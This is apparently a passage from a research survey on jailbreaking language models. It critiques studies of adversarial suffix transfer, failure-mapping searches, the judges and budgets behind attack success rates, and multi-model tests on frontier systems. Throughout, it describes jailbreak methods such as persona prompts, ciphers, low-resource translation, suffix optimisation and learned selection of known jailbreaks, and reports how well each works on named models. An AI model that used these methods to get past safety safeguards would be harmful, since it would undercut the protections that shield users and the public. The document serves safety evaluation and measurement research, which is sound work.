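Even if suffixes exploit a model's internal geometry, transfer between models doesn't require a similar geometry in both. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple example. One network turns an input x into an internal vector φ(x) and computes its output as w · φ(x). A second network multiplies this vector by an invertible matrix and adjusts w to cancel the transformation. The two networks produce identical outputs for every input, so any attack on the input transfers perfectly, however different the internal vectors are.

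By contrast, an attack that adds a vector δ to the internal representation changes the first network's output by w · δ and the second's by w · Qδ, where Q is the matrix that relates the two networks. If Q is a random rotation in H dimensions, the best attack on the first network has an average effect of zero on the second, and the typical size of that effect is 1/√H of the effect on the first. With 4,096 dimensions, that is less than 2%.

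The experimental results are mostly consistent with this analysis. Gupta and colleagues optimised vectors at the input of one language model. These usually had no effect when added to other models with vectors of the same length. Text suffixes optimised on two models that accept both images and text did better on 14 others, where success rates ranged from 0% to 100%. They also report that attacks on representations can transfer between models whose internal geometries are closely aligned.

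*Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025), however, tested 33 text jailbreaks on 20 open models and found that a jailbreak was more likely to transfer if the two models represented harmless prompts similarly and if it was strong on the source model. Jailbreaks that ask the model to adopt a persona transferred far more often than those that hide the request in a cipher, which suggests that the two types exploit different weaknesses.

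To test whether similarity between models causes jailbreaks to transfer, the researchers trained a student model on a teacher model's answers to harmless prompts. The training data also included the student's own refusals of harmful requests, to preserve its safety training. The largest increase in similarity score was from 0.28 to 0.42, for a Qwen-2.5 model trained on a Gemma-2 model's answers. After training, jailbreaks that worked on the student transferred better to the teacher, including new suffixes optimised on the trained student.

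The experiment shows that imitating a model can make attacks transfer to it, but it does not isolate the role of representations. A student that learns to imitate a teacher's answers also behaves more like it, and the counterexample from Gupta and colleagues shows that similar behaviour can be enough for text attacks to transfer. The role of representations is also in doubt because their similarity rose early in training and then levelled off, while transfer kept improving. The researchers suggest that the mismatch arose because they measured similarity at only one layer. Alternatively, training may have changed which jailbreaks worked on the student and left a stronger set. Measuring transfer to a third model, unrelated to the teacher, would test this.

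### Maps of failure

In *Manifold of Failure*, Munshi, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) make the most explicit claim that unsafe behaviour forms a continuous landscape. They use MAP-Elites, a search method that looks for varied good solutions instead of a single best one. A language model scores each prompt from 0 to 1 on how indirectly it phrases the request and how much authority it claims, and these two scores determine its cell in a 25-by-25 grid. Two judges rate the target's response for ten kinds of harm, and the highest rating becomes the prompt's harm score. Each cell keeps only the prompt with the highest harm score so far, and the search creates new prompts by modifying the ones it has kept.

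The table shows the results after 15,000 iterations for each model. Munshi and colleagues call connected areas with scores above 0.5 "attraction basins".

| Target model | Cells filled | Filled cells above 0.5 | Average score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 63% | 94% | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 36% | 64% | 0.73 | 1.00 |
| GPT-5-Mini | 72% | 0% | 0.47 | 0.50 |

The maps cannot measure the dimension of the set of failures, because Munshi and colleagues chose two scales, and any collection of texts scored on two properties would produce a two-dimensional map. They assume that the space is continuous and low-dimensional, and they acknowledge that the true manifold probably has more than two dimensions.

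The evidence for continuity is also weak, because the map keeps only the best prompt in each cell, and more attempts per cell make a success more likely. On Llama-3-8B, 15,000 attempts over 394 filled cells is an average of 38 per cell. If the attempts were spread evenly and each had a 7% chance of scoring above 0.5, regardless of its position on the map, about 94% of the filled cells would contain at least one success, the same as the observed share. The solid red area on the map could therefore arise without any relationship between neighbouring prompts. On GPT-OSS-20B, Munshi and colleagues describe the pattern as rough and fragmented, and report that small changes in a prompt's position switch the outcome.

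The ceiling for GPT-5-Mini may come from the scoring. The score appears to weight the judges' safe-or-unsafe votes and their probability ratings equally, so a response that both judges vote safe could not score above 0.5. GCG's highest score on GPT-OSS-20B was also exactly 0.50. The absence of unsafe verdicts for GPT-5-Mini is still informative, but the plateau on its map may be weak evidence of how the model behaves.

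Munshi and colleagues also argue that no defence that rewrites prompts continuously can remove a basin without harming ordinary use. Let f be the harm score, L the fastest rate at which it changes across the map, and K the corresponding rate for the defence D. For an unsafe prompt x, their bound is

f(D(x)) ≥ 0.5 − LK × (distance from x to the nearest safe prompt).

They estimate L at 6.75 and K at between 13 and 23 for the three defences they tested, and they report no violations of the bound. But if distance is measured on the map, these values make the right-hand side of the bound negative for any prompt more than 0.006 from a safe one, and a cell is 0.04 wide. Scores can't be negative, so the bound holds automatically for most prompts. An L of 6.75 also allows the score to go from 0 to 1 within four cells, which is a weak form of continuity.

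In a smaller experiment with five other models, 28 of the 625 cells contained a successful attack for each model. That is far more overlap than five unrelated maps would have. But the starting prompts and the ways of modifying them may have led each search to the same parts of the grid, and two prompts in the same cell may resemble each other only in their indirectness and claimed authority. A better test of continuity would sample several prompts per cell, regardless of score, and check whether success rates are more alike in neighbouring cells than in distant ones.

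## Studies of how success is counted

The same responses can have a success rate near 100% or near zero, depending on the judge. The number of attempts can change the rate just as much. Studies of judges and benchmarks measure both effects, which helps determine how well a generator's reported success reflects what it has learned.

### Four kinds of judge

The simplest judge searches a response for typical refusal phrases, such as an apology, and counts a success if it finds none. It is fast and consistent, but it tests only whether the model refused, so it counts gibberish as a success and may count a harmful answer that includes a warning as a failure.

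A trained classifier is a model fine-tuned on labelled examples to give a verdict or a risk score. Beaver-Cost and the HarmBench classifier, which judged AmpleGCG-Plus, are examples. Researchers can also give a general-purpose language model written grading instructions, called a rubric. They can change the criterion by editing the rubric, but the verdicts also depend on the model. People can also judge the responses themselves. Researchers usually treat human verdicts as the standard for the other judges, but in a test with 100 attempts at each of 100 requests, people would have to read 10,000 responses per target model.

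Several studies of generators use StrongREJECT, a rubric designed to measure whether a response is useful to an attacker. Souly, Lu and colleagues introduced it in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024). An earlier paper had reported that translating requests into Scots Gaelic succeeded 43% of the time against GPT-4. When Souly and colleagues repeated the attack, most of the full responses were vacuous or incoherent.

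Under the rubric, a language model decides whether the response is a refusal (r = 1) or not (r = 0). It also rates how specific (s) and how convincing (c) the response is, each from 1 to 5. The score is

(1 − r)(s + c − 2)/8,

which runs from 0 to 1. For example, a response that does not refuse, with s = 4 and c = 3, scores 5/8, or 0.625. Every refusal scores 0. For a yes-or-no verdict, researchers also need a threshold. If a success requires a score above 0.5, this example passes, but a response with 3 on both scales scores exactly 0.5 and fails. The rubric rates how convincing an answer is, so a plausible answer that is wrong can still score highly.

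### Comparing judges with people

*JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) compared six judges with the majority verdict of three experts, who agreed with one another about 95% of the time. The test had 300 examples, 200 from jailbreak prompts and 100 from harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

| Judge | Harmless responses accepted | Harmful responses missed | Agreement with experts |
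|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal phrases | 64.2% | 9.1% | 56.0% |
| Llama Guard (classifier) | 9.0% | 60.9% | 72.0% |
| HarmBench (classifier) | 26.8% | 12.7% | 78.3% |
| Llama Guard 2 (classifier) | 13.2% | 10.9% | 87.7% |
| GPT-4 with instructions | 10.0% | 9.1% | 90.3% |
| Llama-3-70B with instructions | 11.6% | 5.5% | 90.7% |

These percentages imply that the experts considered 190 responses harmless and 110 harmful. Llama-3-70B agreed with them on one more response than GPT-4 did, so the test does not show which of these two top judges is better.

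Souly and colleagues paid five people to rate 1,361 responses from 17 jailbreak methods and four models. On a scale from 0 to 1, the refusal-phrase judge scored responses 0.48 higher on average than people did. Its ranking of the methods on GPT-3.5 Turbo correlated at −0.39 with the human ranking, so methods it scored highly tended to be ones people rated poorly. The StrongREJECT rubric, applied by GPT-4o-mini, scored responses only 0.01 higher on average than people did, and its ranking correlated at 0.85 with the human one.

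That average is low partly because the rubric rarely went wrong on responses that people scored zero, which the published averages imply were about three quarters of the total. On the rest, its score differed from the human score by 0.20 on average.

The HarmBench classifier's scores were also only 0.01 too high on average in this study, although it had accepted more than a quarter of the harmless responses in the other study. The two tests used different responses, and errors in opposite directions can cancel out when averaged. An error rate measured on one set of responses therefore may not apply to another, such as the confused answers that gibberish suffixes sometimes produce.

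Refusal phrases are a poor guide to whether an attack succeeded, partly because jailbreaks can make answers worse. Souly and colleagues tested 37 jailbreak methods on Dolphin, a model without safety training that answers harmful requests even without a jailbreak. The methods that were best at preventing refusals in other models tended to lower the quality of Dolphin's answers. The same pattern appeared when they applied the methods to harmless exam questions for GPT-4o. *The Art of the Jailbreak* reports a similar contrast for two generators trained on jailbreak prompts. Their attack success rates were 84% and 98%, but their StrongREJECT scores were 0.22 and 0.21. The two measures are not directly comparable, because one is a share of requests and the other is an average score, but the generator with the higher success rate did not produce better answers.

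### What the benchmarks standardise

*HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) provides 510 harmful tasks, 400 of them text-only, and sets aside 410 for final testing. It generates the target model's responses by taking the most probable token at each step, and limits each response to 512 tokens. It fixes the length because changing that alone could shift success rates by up to 30% under the phrase-matching judges of earlier work. This may be because a longer response has more room for a refusal phrase.

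Mazeika and colleagues also tested classifiers on responses that refuse and then comply, on random harmless paragraphs, and on answers to a different harmful request. Many earlier classifiers failed on these cases. Mazeika and colleagues warn against using the same judge to optimise an attack and to score it, which GASP did with GASPEval.

HarmBench defines attack success as the share of individual test prompts that succeed. If a generator study uses HarmBench's requests but counts a request as a success when any of 100 attempts works, its result can't be compared with HarmBench's figures.

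JailbreakBench has 100 harmful requests, each paired with a harmless one on the same topic to detect models that refuse too much. It standardises the system prompts, formatting, decoding and judge, and it stores the attack prompts and responses so other researchers can rescore them. It leaves the design of the attack open, including its budget. An early version of its leaderboard listed attacks on Llama-2-7B that used from 25 queries to 12.8 million.

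### Eight attacks under three judges

Nguyen and colleagues tested eight attacks on Llama-2-7B, Vicuna-7B and Qwen3-8B with 50 AdvBench requests. They used three judges: a list of refusal phrases, a classifier trained on human preferences between responses, and Qwen3-30B with the StrongREJECT rubric and a threshold of 0.5.

The judges' results differed most for an attack that translates each request into four languages with little training data and keeps the best result. Across the three models, it succeeded on 96.0% of requests when judged by refusal phrases, 62.7% by the classifier and 2.7% by the rubric. It ranked first under the first two judges and last under the rubric. Nguyen and colleagues read 50 of Vicuna's responses and found that 31 only translated the request back into English, without refusing or helping.

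The rubric did not always give the lowest success rate. DeepInception, which hides the request in a layered fictional story, scored 0% with the classifier and 37.3% with the rubric. An attack that rewrites requests persuasively scored 100% on Vicuna with the rubric, 92% with refusal phrases and 18% with the classifier. The phrase list may have counted some answers as refusals because they included warnings. But Qwen3-30B, which applied the rubric, had also written the persuasive prompts, and this may have made its grading lenient.

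Nguyen and colleagues did not check Qwen3's verdicts against independent human labels. They point out that StrongREJECT was previously validated with a different grading model, so that validation doesn't necessarily apply to Qwen3. Qwen3 also seems to have given few intermediate scores. For one attack on Vicuna, 64% of requests passed the threshold and the average score was 0.64, which means nearly every response received either full marks or none.

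Changing the number of attempts reversed the ranking of two attacks on Vicuna. DeepInception succeeded on 32% of requests with one response each, while an attack that repeatedly rephrases the request reached 64% with five separate searches of up to five rounds. When Nguyen and colleagues then gave DeepInception five responses per request and limited the rephrasing attack to one search of up to five rounds, DeepInception rose to 66% and the rephrasing attack fell to 16%. The second comparison equalises the number of responses, but it also removes four of the rephrasing attack's five starting points, so the number of responses may not explain the whole reversal.

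### A hundred attempts without an attack

Nguyen and colleagues also sent each of the 50 requests to Llama-2-7B-Chat 100 times without changing the wording. They set the temperature, which controls how random the model's word choices are, to 0.8. This is the default in Ollama, a program for running open models.

| Judge | One response per request | 100 responses per request |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal phrases | 0% | 100% |
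| Classifier | 0% | 80% |
| Qwen3-30B with the rubric | 0% | 50% |
| Informal human reading | – | about 42% |

The 100% means that every request got at least one response without a listed refusal phrase. Some of those responses were incoherent text containing words from the request. The human figure is also rough because it rests on one author's subjective judgement, though that author largely agreed with the rubric on the requests it counted as successes. With only 50 requests, the 95% confidence interval around the rubric's 50% runs from about 37% to 63%.

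The results for one response and for 100 are compatible. If every response had an independent 0.7% chance of success, about half of the requests would succeed within 100 attempts, but trying each of the 50 requests once would produce no successes about 70% of the time. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that safety training may make harmful answers rare without ruling them out. They leave this as a hypothesis because some of the additional successes may be incoherent responses that the judge wrongly counted.

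Any generator tested at K = 100 needs this control, because it too gives the target 100 chances to answer. The control is unnecessary if the target always picks its most probable token, as in the AmpleGCG experiments.

The 46-point difference between the 50% and SALSA's 96% on Llama-2-13b-chat is not a reliable measure of the suffixes' effect, because the two experiments used different model sizes, requests and judges, and Rajput and Subramanyam do not report their decoding settings. Baselines vary widely even for one model. On Vicuna-7B, the list of refusal phrases that Nguyen and colleagues used gave 30% for one unchanged attempt per request, whereas the keyword judge in the LIAR study gave 6.7% for 100 such attempts.

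Even within one study, a small difference between two success rates can hide a large effect. Suppose an unchanged request succeeds on 3% of attempts and a generator's suffixes double that to 6%. If all requests are equally difficult, the rates of at least one success in K = 100 attempts are 95% and 99.8%. At K = 10 they are 26% and 46%. Reporting both rates over a range of K would show the difference.

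### How small judging errors add up

Suppose an attack never works, but the judge wrongly accepts 1% of failed responses. By the budget formula, the chance of at least one false success in 100 independent attempts is

1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63%.

A test with 100 requests would therefore report about 63 successes. At an error rate of 0.1%, it would report nine or ten. Keeping the figure below 5% would require a judge that mistakes no more than about one in 2,000 failed responses for a success. Confirming that rate would take roughly 6,000 failed responses judged without an error, but the JailbreakBench validation included 190.

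The calculation assumes that the judge's errors occur at random. If they are concentrated on a few unusual requests, they affect fewer requests overall. The error rates of 10% or more in the JailbreakBench validation also can't be used directly in the formula, because that test deliberately included harmless responses that resemble harmful ones, whereas many failed attempts are plain refusals.

The repeated-request experiment gives a rough idea of a realistic false-positive rate. Under the rubric, 25 of the 50 requests counted as successes, while the human reader counted about 21. If the other four were false positives, they came from 29 requests with no real success. An error rate of about 0.15% per response would produce that many over 100 attempts per request.

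A baseline of unchanged requests corrects for only some of these errors, because bare requests draw fewer confused answers than requests with gibberish suffixes. Random suffixes of the same length would be a better control. Human checking is also more practical than it may seem with 10,000 responses, because one truly harmful response is enough to count a request as broken, so a reader can stop at the first confirmed success for each request.

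### When two rates are comparable

Chouldechova and colleagues set out two conditions that together make a comparison of success rates meaningful. The first, conceptual coherence, requires the rates to estimate quantities worth comparing. As an example, they cite a 2023 study in which Generation Exploitation, a method that varies the target's decoding settings, reached 89% on Llama 2 13B Chat while GCG reached 31%. Generation Exploitation was allowed 392 responses per request, and GCG was allowed one.

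They also found that the effect of decoding settings depends on the number of attempts. They sent each of 100 MaliciousInstruct requests to the same model 49 times under each of many decoding settings. The average success rate of a single response stayed near 20%, except at the highest temperatures, but the share of requests with at least one success rose steadily with temperature. More randomness made many requests less likely to succeed on a single attempt, but it gave others a small chance where they had almost none, and over many attempts a small chance can produce a success.

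The second condition is measurement validity, meaning that the test must measure what it claims to. A test can fail this condition because of the requests it uses. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten supposedly harmful requests about political activities from a published comparison. They found that answering would clearly violate OpenAI's policy in one case, be borderline in seven and be acceptable in two.

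A judge can also distort a comparison if its errors differ between models. Let α be the true success rate, T the share of real successes that the judge accepts and F the share of failures that it wrongly accepts. For one response per request, the expected measured rate is

Tα + F(1 − α).

In one example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two models each have a true attack success rate of 50%, and the judge is 80% accurate on both, but the measured rates are 46% and 60%. This can happen if the judge's true positive rate (T) is 76% and its false positive rate (F) is 16% for the first model, while T is 90% and F is 30% for the second. Researchers who know T and F for each model can recover the true rate as (measured rate − F)/(T − F). Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting judge errors separately for each target model and attack. They cite one attack that succeeded on 24% of requests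 to Claude Haiku and 40% to Claude 3.5 Sonnet under a rule-based judge. Using ChatGPT as the judge reversed the order, with rates of 64% and 36%.

Another possible reason for conflicting results is that researchers reimplement each other's attacks badly. *Jailbreak Foundry* (Fang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) used AI agents to rebuild 30 published attacks and tested each one under conditions as close as possible to the original paper's. The rebuilt attacks' success rates were on average 0.26 percentage points higher than the published ones, with individual differences from −16 to +20 points and a typical size of 5.7. This average is biased slightly upward, because only attacks that fell more than 10 points short got a second round of repairs. Still, most of the published rates were roughly repeatable under their own protocols. This doesn't show that the rates are valid, since a judge that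 counts useless translations as successes will do so again when the test is repeated.

### One configuration or many

Most attacks have settings that researchers can adjust, and papers often report only the best result. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, propose two further measures. The Variant Sensitivity Measure is

(best success rate − mean success rate)/best success rate,

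and is near zero if all configurations do about equally well. Union Coverage is the share of requests on which at least one configuration succeeds.

They tested PAIR, in which one language model repeatedly revises prompts for another, with three instruction templates and one to three rounds of revision. On Mistral-7B, the best of the nine configurations succeeded on 69% of requests and the mean was 39.7%, giving a sensitivity of 0.425. Union Coverage was 88%. They also tested 36 configurations of bijection learning, which teaches the target model a letter-substitution code and then sends the request in that code. On Mistral-7B, the best configuration succeeded on 81% of requests, the mean was 16% and Union Coverage was 100%.

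Maple and colleagues conclude that different configurations break different requests. However, Union Coverage also counts a request as broken if any of several attempts succeeds, so it needs the same control as a generator does. With one round of revision on Mistral-7B, the three PAIR templates succeeded on 19%, 17% and 24% of requests. Three independent attempts with these rates would together succeed on 49% of requests, and the measured union was 48%. After three rounds, the expected union was 93% and the measured union was 88%. The unions are therefore no larger than independent attempts would produce, and running one template three times might have done as well.

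Another likely explanation for the high sensitivity in the bijection result is that the code itself works badly on small models. The best configuration on Mistral-7B left all 26 letters unchanged, so it sent the request in plain text after a teaching example. An unchanged request without the example might have done nearly as well, but Maple and colleagues do not report that baseline.

Both measures also depend on which configurations researchers include. Adding useless ones lowers the mean and raises the sensitivity, while adding any configuration cannot lower the union. Maple and colleagues therefore ask for the full list of configurations and the result of each. For a generator, that list would include the decoding method, the temperature and the length of the suffixes.

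### What a comparable result must state

The recommendations from these studies largely overlap. For a generator, they amount to six pieces of information.

| Item | What to report |
|---|---|
| Success criterion | Whether a success means no refusal or useful harmful help, with the judge's version, instructions and threshold |
| Budget | Attempts per request, including any during training or search, the stopping rule, and success at several values of K |
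| Decoding | Temperature and other sampling settings for the generator and the target, the system prompt and the maximum response length |
| Baseline | Unchanged requests and random suffixes with the same target, settings, judge and number of attempts |
| Judge error | False positives and missed successes, checked by people on responses from each attack and target, and false positives over all K attempts |
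| Uncertainty | Confidence intervals, repeated runs of the whole procedure and outcomes for each request |

The number of requests limits the precision of a success rate, however many attempts each request gets. For a success rate near 50%, the 95% margin of error is about 14 percentage points with 50 requests, 10 with 100 and 5.5 with the 313 in the StrongREJECT dataset. Reporting the outcome for each request would allow the paired test missing from SALSA's comparison with its own corpus.

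## Tests across many models and on current systems

If successful attacks share a structure that doesn't depend on the model, an attack that works on one model should tend to work on others. Testing this requires running many attacks on many models under a single protocol, because otherwise a difference in attack success between two models could come from the judge or the sampling budget. Several groups published evaluations of this kind in 2026, some on that year's frontier systems. People designed most of the attacks, so the results are only indirect evidence about trained generators.

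### Thirty attacks on ten models

Fang and colleagues rebuilt 30 published jailbreaks and ran each on ten models, using AdvBench requests, each attack's default settings and GPT-4o as the judge. The table shows three of these models, including GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI.

| Target model | Mean success rate | Lowest | Highest | Attacks that never succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 78.8% | 50% | 100% | 0 of 30 |
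| GPT-5.1 | 29.5% | 0% | 94% | 6 of 30 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 9.1% | 0% | 82% | 15 of 30 |

The success rate of a single attack could range from 0% to 100% depending on the target model. One version of the JAIL-CON attack succeeded on every request to Qwen3-14B and 94% of those to GPT-5.1, but on none to GPT-OSS-120B. Many attacks worked more broadly, and 20 of the 30 had success rates of at least 50% on six or more of the ten models.

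Some models refuse more of everything, so a wide range doesn't by itself show that models have different weaknesses. If models differed only in their general resistance, every attack would do better on GPT-5.1 than on GPT-OSS-120B, but one called Mousetrap apparently did worse. It succeeded on 82% of requests to GPT-OSS-120B. The published averages imply a rate of at most 71% on GPT-5.1, and it would be that high only if two other attacks in the same group never worked on that model.

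The effect of a prompt's form also varied by model. Attacks that put the request into a formal structure, such as code, succeeded 65.2% of the time on average against GPT-5.1 and 2.1% against GPT-OSS-120B. Fang and colleagues suggest that developers train commercial assistants to handle structured requests reliably, and that this may also make the assistants more likely to answer harmful ones. Only three of the 30 attacks are of this type, so adding a few more could change the averages a lot.

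### Sampling compared with feedback

A generator such as SALSA draws suffixes without using the target's answers, while other attacks use each refusal to revise the next prompt. Fang and colleagues sorted the 30 attacks into groups to compare these approaches. Six attacks rely on feedback from the target, five draw random variants of a prompt without using the responses, and the rest send a single prompt or keep a record of their own attempts.

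Feedback attacks had the highest average across all ten models, at 60.3%. They reached 71.5% on GPT-4, compared with 45.0% for sampling, but 26.8% on GPT-5.1, where sampling reached 50.9%. Fang and colleagues suggest that the value of feedback depends on how informative a model's refusals are.

The reversal depends on a single method, JAIL-CON. Two of the five sampling attacks are versions of it, and they succeeded on 94% and 90% of requests to GPT-5.1. Without them, the average for sampling attacks falls to about 23.5%, slightly below the average for feedback attacks. Counting the two versions as one attack gives a sampling average of about 41%. The attacks also had different budgets, because each kept its default number of attempts.

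The comparison shows that an attack can succeed on a fairly recent model without feedback if it samples the right kind of prompt, but it doesn't show that a trained generator would produce such prompts. All five sampling attacks vary a design that a person wrote, and none of the 30 attacks is a learned suffix generator. If a generator only samples, and none of the suffixes it can produce work on a target, drawing more won't help, whereas an attack that uses feedback can move away from prompts that fail.

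### Learning which known jailbreaks to use

In *Jailbreaking for the Average Jane*, Shukla, Ritik and colleagues (2026) studied a much simpler kind of learned distribution. They collected 70 known jailbreaks and used bandit algorithms to learn which ones succeed most often. The algorithm tries one jailbreak on each request and shifts probability towards those that work. After about 9,000 requests, the researchers fixed the probabilities and tested them on 1,239 new requests. Like a generator, the resulting system samples attacks from a learned distribution, but it can't write new ones.

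Across 15 open models, unaltered requests succeeded 44% of the time on average, and the best single jailbreak raised this to about 73%. Thompson sampling, a bandit algorithm, beat a random choice from the 70 jailbreaks by 37 percentage points. It averaged 84.6% when the training and test requests covered different topics, so a random choice must have succeeded a little under half the time, barely more often than unaltered requests. In this test, learning which jailbreaks work on a target made far more difference than having a large collection of them.

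Letting the attacker try five different jailbreaks on each request also raised average success, to 97% with the best algorithm. Repeating the same prompt would not have helped, because the target models always chose their most probable next token.

The learned probabilities often transferred to other models. Those learned on Gemma-3-12B succeeded on 87% of requests to Gemma-3-27B, compared with 89% for probabilities learned on the larger model itself. Those learned on Llama-3.3-70B reached 83% to 91% on five smaller models from other families. Some of this success comes from requests the targets would have answered anyway.

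OpenAI's gpt-oss models were an exception. On the 20-billion-parameter version, the jailbreaks that worked best on the other models succeeded only about 6% of the time, while Thompson sampling, trained on that model, found less obvious ones and reached 49%. This is better evidence that the model's weaknesses differ from those of other models than a low average success rate would be, because it did have weaknesses that the usual jailbreaks missed.

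Shukla and colleagues also ran a small test on Grok, a closed model, using probabilities learned on Llama-3.1-8B. The attack succeeded on 21% of requests, but the result varied with the model's settings and the time of day. The 21% figure is hard to interpret without the success rate for unaltered requests to the same system.

### Suffixes optimised on several vocabularies

Fang and colleagues left out attacks that need a model's gradients, so their 30 attacks include no GCG suffixes. *Jailbreaking LLMs Without Gradients or Priors* (Nurlanov, Schmidt and Bernard, 2026) provides newer evidence on whether optimised suffixes transfer between models. Its method, RAILS, changes tokens at random and keeps the changes that make the model more likely to begin its reply by agreeing. RAILS needs the source model's output probabilities but not its gradients, which makes it easier to optimise one suffix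 on several models with different tokenisers.

The table shows how often these suffixes worked on three closed models from 2023 and 2024, with up to 20 prompts per request.

| Source models | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 Turbo | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 68.3% | 14.6% | 31.7% |
| Llama-2, Vicuna and Qwen | 82.9% | 12.2% | 51.2% |
| Llama-3, Vicuna and Qwen | 61.0% | 22.0% | 41.5% |

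Nurlanov and colleagues conclude that the suffixes transfer mainly because the source models have different vocabularies. Adding source models raised success on GPT-3.5 and Gemini. On GPT-4, success rose only when Llama-3 replaced Llama-2, and that change lowered success on the other two targets. The main results use the best set of source models for each target, so no single set achieved all three results. All the percentages match fractions of 41, which suggests a test set of 41 requests. The rise on GPT-4 from 12.2% to 22.0% would then be four more successful requests.

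Nurlanov and colleagues also looked for a mechanism in the tokens. On average, 49.0% of one model's vocabulary also appears in another's. But when two models split the same suffix into tokens, 84.0% of the tokens match if the suffix was optimised on several models, and 81.1% if it was optimised on one. They interpret the higher figure as a sign of shared adversarial patterns.

The difference between 84.0% and 81.1% is small, and the comparison with 49.0% is misleading because a vocabulary includes many rare tokens, whereas most text consists of common ones that nearly every model has. Ordinary English sentences might match just as well. The transfer results are also evidence against the vocabulary explanation, because replacing Llama-2 with Llama-3 moved the success rates on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in opposite directions, even though those two models use the same tokens.

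Suffixes of 40 to 60 tokens worked best on the source model, but those of 5 to 20 tokens transferred better to other models. Nurlanov and colleagues suggest that longer suffixes overfit by exploiting details of the source model. If so, the suffixes that score highest on a source model could be the wrong training examples for a generator meant to attack other models.

### Random and expert-built combinations

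*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) tests how well frontier systems resist large numbers of low-effort attacks. Working with the research organisation FAR.AI, the researchers assembled 67 jailbreak techniques. Twenty-three of these carry the harmful request, and the others add to the prompt or transform it. The researchers drew 1,000 combinations at random from more than 100 million possible ones, and an experienced red-teamer built another 500 by hand.

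The requests covered five domains: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear threats, explosives, and cyberattacks. A combination counted as a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on at least 75% of the 72 requests in one domain. To save computation, each combination first had to succeed on half of eight requests, then on half of 24 others.

| Target model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert combinations |
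|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 (6.3%) | 385 (77%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 (1.8%) | 231 (46%) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports no universal jailbreaks for Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5, the two most resistant models. It estimates that one would cost at least $14,000, which is a statistical lower limit, not the price of a successful attack. A test of 1,000 random combinations could find no universal jailbreaks even if up to about 0.3% of all combinations were universal. On Grok and Gemini, many random attempts were enough to find universal jailbreaks, at an estimated average cost of $58 each on Grok and $278 on Gemini. Expertise made a combination 12 times as likely to be universal on Grok and 26 times as likely on Gemini.

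The judge's errors make the 75% threshold stricter than it looks. Timm and colleagues compared its verdicts with human labels on 600 responses and found that it counted 2.3% of failures as successes but missed 23.6% of real successes. If those misses were spread evenly, a combination that worked on every request would score about 76%, just above the threshold. A zero in the table therefore doesn't mean that every combination failed on most requests.

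### A correlation from ten points

Timm and colleagues also compared where the two sets of attacks succeeded. For Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, they calculated the average success rates of the random and expert combinations in each of the five domains. The rank correlation across the ten pairs of rates was 0.93, where 1 would mean that the ten cases ranked in the same order for both sets. They conclude that expertise strengthens attacks on weaknesses that random search already finds and doesn't reveal different ones.

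With ten points, a 95% confidence interval for the correlation would run from about 0.7 to 0.98 even if the points were independent. They aren't independent, because the same five sets of requests appear once for each of the two models. The judge also missed about a third of real successes in biology but 11% in cyberattacks, which would lower both sets of rates in the same domains and raise the correlation.

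Some of the agreement follows from the design. Both sets use the same 67 techniques and give the 23 request-carrying ones roughly equal shares, and one person chose all the expert combinations. More importantly, domains group attacks by topic, not by how the attack works. If a developer protects against chemical weapons less thoroughly than against biological ones, two unrelated attacks will both do better on chemistry. The correlation is good evidence that safeguards on these two models are uneven across topics, but it has little bearing on whether successful attacks have a common structure.

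### Claude Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1

*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) tested three Anthropic models with 7,826 harmful requests. Franco heads the AI Security Lab at the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence and used HackAgent, a toolkit that the lab develops. An open language model without safety training wrote the prompts for three of the four attacks, TAP, PAIR and PAP. TAP and PAIR revise their prompts based on the target's responses, while PAP rewords the request persuasively once. The fourth, H4RM3L, applies fixed disguises to the request.

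| Attack | What counts as one attempt | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | A search of up to about two dozen prompts | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| PAIR | A search of up to 96 prompts | 7.66% | 4.70% | not run |
| PAP | One prompt | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| H4RM3L | One of six disguised versions | 0.17% | 0.04% | not run |

The PAIR tests covered only some of the requests. A panel of five models from different companies reviewed every response that the attack software had flagged as harmful, and at least four had to agree that a response was harmful for it to count as a success. The panel could remove false positives but not recover successes that the software had missed. On TAP and PAP together, requiring one vote instead of four would raise the attack success rate for Opus 4.8 from 5.76% to 10.39%, and requiring all five would lower it to 1.37%. Fable 5 had the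 lowest rate under every rule, but the order of Opus 4.8 and Fable 5.1 reversed when only one or two votes were required.

Franco reports successes as a share of attempts, which can't be compared with a generator's success at K = 100. PAP comes closest to a single-sample rate, succeeding on 3.00% of single attempts against Opus 4.8. If attempts are independent, its rate at K = 100 could be anywhere from 3% to 95%, depending on how the successes are spread across requests. A single TAP or PAIR attempt already includes many prompts. H4RM3L had six attempts per request, so up to about 1% of requests to Opus 4.8 may have succeeded at least once.

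About half of the recorded successes in the TAP searches came at the first step (247 of 477 on Fable 5 and 364 of 670 on Fable 5.1), presumably before the attacking model had seen any response. These successes therefore needed only a well-written prompt and a few tries, without feedback. This weakens Franco's explanation, which attributes most of the successes to attacks that adapt to refusals. The totals here don't match the panel's, so they seem to come from a different count.

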